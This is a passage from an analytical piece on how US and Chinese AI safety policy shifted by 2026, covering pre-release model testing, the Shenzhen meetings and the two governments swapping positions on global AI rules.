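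In November, Bessent wanted the United States and China to compare their methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Yet on its first day, the Trump administration had cancelled a requirement to report safety tests.

Much of the 2023 programme did not come back. In September, Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails that might threaten the American lead. At the Shenzhen meetings, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington had regained its interest in what dangerous models can do and who might get hold of them, but not in international regulation.

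This recovery weakens the comparison between Western decline and Chinese growth, because by 2026 officials in both countries were reacting to the same models. It also makes scientists' influence harder to identify in either. Scientists had been describing automated cyberattacks for years, but the American government changed course after a company built a system that could carry them out.

The US and Chinese governments had nearly swapped public positions since 2023, when Biden's officials pressed a reluctant China to discuss AI safety. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination on safety while Trump argued against global rules. But Xi's request required no change from Chinese developers, who still did not have to test models for loss of control before release.
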